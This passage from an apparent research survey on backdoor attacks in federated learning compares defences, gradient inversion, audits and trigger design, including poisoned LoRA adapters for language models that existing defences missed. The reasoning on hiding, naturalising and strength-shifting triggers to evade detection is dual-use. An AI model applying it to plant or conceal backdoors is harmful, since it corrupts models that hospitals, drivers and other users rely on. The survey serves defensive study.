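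Hiding the trigger might help an attacker against this defence. Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested only patch triggers and left other kinds for later work. Honest clients may find it harder to reconstruct a trigger that covers the whole picture or differs from one picture to the next, but a trigger can have either property without being faint.

### What secure aggregation rules out

Clipping, Multi-Krum, FLAME and Coward all need each client's individual update or model, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the earlier example with three clients, the true changes were 0.2, 0.1 and 4.0, but the server received 4.2, −1.9 and 2.0. If it clipped these at 1, it would get 1, −1 and 1. This would shrink the honest clients' contributions along with the attacker's, and the secret numbers would no longer cancel out. The sum would be 1.0, whereas clipping the true changes would give 1.3.

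*FORTA* (2025) describes this conflict as fundamental, because a server needs to see updates to find bad ones, but privacy requires hiding them from the server. Some cryptographic schemes let the server learn how far apart the updates are without seeing the updates themselves. Multi-Krum needs only these distances, though they don't solve its problem with uneven data. Coward needs more than distances, because it has to run each client's model on the warped characters.

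FLIP should remain compatible with secure aggregation, since the honest clients run the defense and the server treats all updates alike. The server can still prune the averaged model.

### Too much agreement among language models

Much of the recent work concerns large language models, where the trigger is a word or phrase rather than a pattern in a picture. Clients usually adapt such a model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For one version of Llama 2, clients train about 17 million values instead of 6.7 billion.

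Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FedGraph* that malicious clients in this setting often revealed themselves by sending similar updates, because they shared a goal. Honest clients' updates point in many directions because their texts differ. FedGraph links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. If four of ten clients are malicious, with similarities of about 0.9 to one another, and all other pairs are near 0.5, only the attackers are linked. The six honest clients all have the same position in the network, with no links, so they form the majority group and the attackers stand out.

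With up to four attackers among ten clients, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones. In the same tests, FLAME caught 15.9% and wrongly flagged 49.5%. FLAME favours clients whose updates point the same way, so this is what one would expect if the attackers' updates were the most alike. When the data were very uneven, FedGraph's detection rate fell to 85.3% on average and to 56.3% for one of the five attacks. FedGraph also needs at least two attackers with a common goal, because a lone attacker would probably look like one more scattered client.

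The test models were also poor at their ordinary task, which makes the results harder to apply to a useful system. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. With FedGraph it was 353, and with the other defences it was far worse. A perplexity of 353 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 353 equally likely words.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a small classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious LoRA updates before federated training starts. The method needs none of the clients' data, but somebody has to supply realistic examples of attacks.

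### Poison spread across honest clients

When the server can see individual updates, data-free detection now works well in tests. Coward detected nearly all attackers on images, with both visible and faint triggers, even when the data was very uneven. But these tests assume that the poison comes from malicious clients whose updates differ in some way from honest ones.

That assumption fails if the attacker plants poisoned data with many honest clients, for instance by publishing it where they are likely to collect it. Each client then trains normally, and every update may carry a small part of the backdoor. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Zhao and others achieved attack success rates above 85% on language models by poisoning less than 10% of the training data in this way. Existing federated defences missed the attack because they look for malicious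 clients.

Even if the server noticed the problem, rejecting clients would be a poor remedy, because it might have to reject most of them. *ProtegoFed* (2026) therefore looks for poisoned examples in the clients' data. It lets clients draw on information from the whole federation, since one client's data may not be enough to recognise the poison. If the same attack works on images, inspecting updates is least useful to the server when honest people hold the poisoned pictures. Those people can look at the pictures, so an attacker who relies on them would again have a reason to hide the trigger.

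## Whether the inputs are really out of sight

An honest client can look through its own pictures, but the server is not supposed to see any client's pictures. However, the server can sometimes reconstruct a client's pictures from the update the client computed by training on them. If servers could do this reliably, an attacker would again have a reason to hide the trigger during training.

### Reconstructing pictures from an update

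Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this technique, gradient inversion, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The server knows the global model, so it can compute the gradient that any given picture would produce. It starts with random noise as its guess, compares the resulting gradient with the one the client sent, and adjusts the guess to make this number smaller:

distance between (gradient from the guess) and (gradient from the client)

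After thousands of adjustments, the guess may resemble the client's picture. The first public version attacked small, simple networks.

For some networks, the server can calculate the picture directly. Suppose every neuron in the first layer receives every pixel. When a picture activates one of these neurons, the gradient for each of its weights is the corresponding pixel's value times some number c. The gradient for its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input, is c. If the picture has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and c is 0.4, the update contains 0.08, 0.20 and 0.36 for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the fourth gives the exact picture.

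Clients usually train on a batch of several pictures at a time. If two pictures in a batch activate the same neuron, the division gives a mixture of them. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) found a way to separate many of these mixtures. If one neuron responds only to picture A and another to both A and B, the server recovers A from the first, subtracts A's contribution from the second and recovers B from the remainder. The method recovered 94% to 100% of the ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128, without any tampering with the model.

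Copies this exact would show a white square and might preserve a message in the lowest bits. But the method needs a network whose first layer connects every neuron to every pixel, while most image classifiers begin with layers that process small patches. It also needs a client that sends the gradient from a single training step, and clients usually take many steps before they send anything. The test network had only two layers and started from random weights.

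### How much a server can recover in practice

Inversion works much less well on modern networks. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked five image classifiers. The conditions favoured the server, because the client trained on one picture for one step and the server knew the label. They recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of the five classifiers. When the client trained that classifier on two pictures, the result was almost pure noise.

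Valadi and colleagues used a single target picture in each setting, and their server had no generative model trained on similar images, which can improve reconstructions considerably. They also warn that their conclusions don't cover common medical-imaging networks, which are often small, work at low resolution and resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) reconstructed medical images in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, but according to Valadi and colleagues, their attack relied heavily on knowing how such images are usually structured. A server that fills gaps with what a normal scan looks like might leave the trigger out of its reconstruction.

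Training for many steps also makes a client's pictures harder to reconstruct. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested clients that went through their CIFAR-100 pictures one to five times before sending an update. Even when the server knew the client's settings and could imitate its training, the best reconstructions had a PSNR of only 15.2, which means pixel values were typically off by about 44 out of 255. The text hidden in the lowest bits and the sample-specific noise both change pixel values by much less, so an error of this size would hide either one. A white square might still show, although the server could mistake a flaw in the reconstruction for a trigger.

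A server with moderately good reconstructions would therefore be more likely to catch crude triggers than faint ones, which is a reason to hide triggers. But the conditions that suit backdoors hardly overlap with those that suit inversion. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, found that inversion works only early in training, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early soon fade. Guo and colleagues also got worse reconstructions when pictures in a batch shared a label, as all the poisoned images do in dirty-label poisoning. With four CIFAR-10 pictures, the PSNR fell from 22.0 when all the labels differed to 14.0 when they were all the same. Finally, a malicious client controls its own training and can choose conditions under which inversion fails.

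Secure aggregation makes the server's task even harder, because the server would have to separate the images of every client in the round and couldn't tell whose they were. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that the sum of the clients' updates can still leak information when there are few clients, as when the clients are institutions, but its experiments used language models.

A server that tampers with the model can recover much more. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the server alters the weights it sends out to isolate single training examples and verify that it has recovered them correctly. An earlier attack of this kind recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet pictures from one batch in ten rounds. However, *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) shows that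 clients can detect tampering by checking for improbable weights and for unusual changes in the loss and gradients. A malicious client could run the same checks and behave honestly in any round where they detect tampering.

### Looking for triggers would mean looking at everyone

No published study appears to have recovered a trigger through gradient inversion. The closest is *FedInv* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which describes a defence against backdoors. For each client, the server generates a set of artificial images whose gradient roughly matches the client's update. It then compares these sets and leaves out clients whose sets are unusual. When eight of 20 clients were malicious, the defence cut the success rate of a BadNets trigger on handwritten digits from 94.9% under plain averaging to 0.07%.

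Zhao and colleagues designed the artificial images to look nothing like the clients' pictures in order to protect privacy. The server rejects an odd update without seeing a white square, so the method is another way of comparing updates.

Reconstructing training images clearly enough to reveal a trigger would defeat the purpose of federated learning. The server doesn't know in advance which client is malicious, so it would have to reconstruct every client's images. If the clients were hospitals, reconstructions sharp enough to show a small square on one hospital's scans would also expose patients at all the others.

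Even the possibility of inversion can end a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that inversion might expose personal data, and the project did not continue. The data were tables rather than images, and Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning where someone has assessed the risk. But a server that deliberately inverted updates would be doing what the authority feared.

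### Audits among hospitals or banks

Hospitals or banks in a small federation know their partners and have contracts with them. They could also agree to let an auditor visit each member and check a random sample of its training images and labels, without any image leaving the building. This would be harder with phones, because a phone may take part in one round and never return, and its owner is unlikely to let a stranger look through the photographs on it.

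Even a small sample could expose an attack that poisons many pictures. If a member has poisoned 500 of its 1,000 pictures, a random sample of ten will include at least one poisoned picture 99.9% of the time. If it has poisoned only three, a random sample of 100 will include at least one about 27% of the time.

An attacker who expects an audit has a reason to hide the trigger. But an auditor who can read the scans may still notice a wrong label, so the attacker would also need clean-label poisoning, which is less reliable.

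A dishonest member could also show the auditor a clean set of images and train on another. To rule this out, the auditor would have to repeat the training on the inspected images and check that it produces the update the member sent. Inspection alone is better suited to finding planted images that an honest hospital has unknowingly accepted.

### Who sees the input when the model is in use

Qiao and colleagues argue for faint triggers because a person may look at a picture before the finished model classifies it, like the administrators Li, Xue and colleagues imagined at the front door. How often anyone looks depends on the deployment.

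A phone keyboard that predicts the next word takes text rather than images, and the person typing sees all of it. In the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the trigger is the beginning of a sentence, which the victim types. The attacker can't add a hidden pattern because they have no access to the input, and a strange string of characters would be useless because nobody would type it. The trigger has to consist of words that people use anyway, which don't need to be hidden.

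Medical images are a better case for invisibility. A Delft master's thesis by Shokri Kalisa (2023), *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning*, describes a hypothetical heart-disease detector, trained across hospitals, that labels a sick patient healthy when the input contains a small square or plus sign. A doctor reading the same image might not worry about a square near the edge, where X-rays often carry letters for left and right, but a square over the heart probably would worry them. A hidden trigger would make the wrong answer look like an ordinary mistake. The doctor may still notice that the answer is wrong, and the attacker still needs a way to alter the image between the scanner and the model. If the hospital uses the model to sort scans before any doctor looks at them, even a crude trigger could cause harm before anyone sees it.

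Nobody watches a traffic-sign camera's frames as the car classifies them, but anyone in the street can see the sign. Unless the attacker has broken into the car's computer, they have to change the sign itself, and a sticker can't add faint noise that shifts every pixel by one step. Gu and colleagues' yellow square is in plain view, but passers-by would probably take it for litter or a prank. Investigators might look at the recorded frames after a crash, and they would find a sticker more easily than the faint noise this attacker can't add.

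### Sunglasses and a blue cap

An attacker who can't hide the trigger can choose one that looks ordinary, like the green cars of 2018. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, who also ran the experiment on trigger colours, tested this idea against several defences in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026). Their attack is called SABLE, short for "Semantics-Aware Backdoor for Learning".

Their first task was again to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs. Eight clients, two of them malicious, had 1,000 pictures each. An image-editing model added sunglasses to 300 of each malicious client's faces, matching the shape and lighting of the face, and the attackers labelled the results "black hair". The second task used German traffic signs, with 500 pictures per client. Each malicious client had 100 stop signs with a small blue cap just above the sign, labelled as a different right-of-way sign.

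SABLE also trains the model to represent the clean and triggered versions of a picture differently, while keeping the attacker's update close to the global model. Herath and colleagues compared it with a simpler attack that used clean and triggered pictures without these additions or scaling. They tested both attacks against plain averaging and four defences. One of the defences, FilterFL, tries to extract what each update adds to the model and exclude backdoors. The table gives attack success rates for two common network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with the simpler attack first and SABLE second.

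| Server's rule | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 | Signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.2% / 81.3% | 91.6% / 91.7% | 96.6% / 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% / 86.5% | 84.7% / 83.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% / 84.5% | 79.1% / 94.5% | 63.4% / 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% / 59.8% | 70.3% / 80.2% | 98.8% / 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% / 87.8% | 57.6% / 78.1% | 89.8% / 90.0% |

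Even the simpler attack succeeded more than half the time in every test, so an attacker can plant an ordinary-looking trigger without much sophistication. SABLE's additions helped most against Multi-Krum on both tasks and against FilterFL on faces, but they sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. Under Multi-Krum, ResNet-18's clean accuracy on faces was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only honest clients trained it.

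The attackers had several advantages. They made up a quarter of the clients and took part in every round, which is conceivable in a small consortium but far beyond the realistic limit for phones. The example instruction to the image editor asks for black sunglasses, and the target label was black hair. In the team's other experiment, black sunglasses worked better than white ones for that target. Herath and colleagues don't report how often a model without a backdoor gets the hair colour of people in sunglasses wrong, so some of these successes may be ordinary errors.

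Some of the triggers look more natural than others. A person in sunglasses looks ordinary, but a blue cap on a stop sign looks odd, even if few people would suspect an attack on a car's software. All the triggers were digital edits, and the team leaves tests with real objects for later work.

As with the green cars, strangers wearing sunglasses may also set off the backdoor by accident, and honest clients' pictures of sunglasses may weaken it. A rarer object avoids both problems but attracts more attention.

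Herath and colleagues warn that a defence tested only on corner patches may look more robust than it is. They didn't test this directly, because they never ran a corner patch against the same defences. The warning is still reasonable, since at least one defence, FLIP, had been tried only on patches. But a natural trigger doesn't defeat every defence, since Coward caught nearly all the malicious updates that used one.

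### A trigger that changes strength

The attacker can use different trigger strengths in training and in use. Chen and colleagues' insider made the trigger fainter in training than in use, but a malicious client in federated learning might prefer the reverse.

Shokri Kalisa's thesis varies the brightness of the trigger's pixels in federated attacks and reports that networks have trouble recognising a trigger weaker than the one they trained on. Training on a weak trigger and using a stronger one improved the attack.

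The toy model with cats and trucks suggests why. The truck score has to exceed 3 before the model classifies a cat as a truck. If a full-strength square makes its neuron output 1, training might settle on a weight of 3.5. At half strength the output is 0.5 and the truck score is only 1.75, so the backdoor fails. If the client trains with the half-strength square instead, the weight has to be about 7 to produce the same score of 3.5, and a full-strength square then produces a score of about 7.

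An attacker who needs a faint trigger once the model is in use may therefore have to train on one that is at least as faint, even though nobody will see the training images. This weakens the claim that a crude trigger works just as well for training in a federated attack. The claim holds when the trigger can also be crude in use, as with a sticker on a road sign. The attacker may still want to include fainter versions in training, because fog or poor light can make the sticker fainter in the camera's images.
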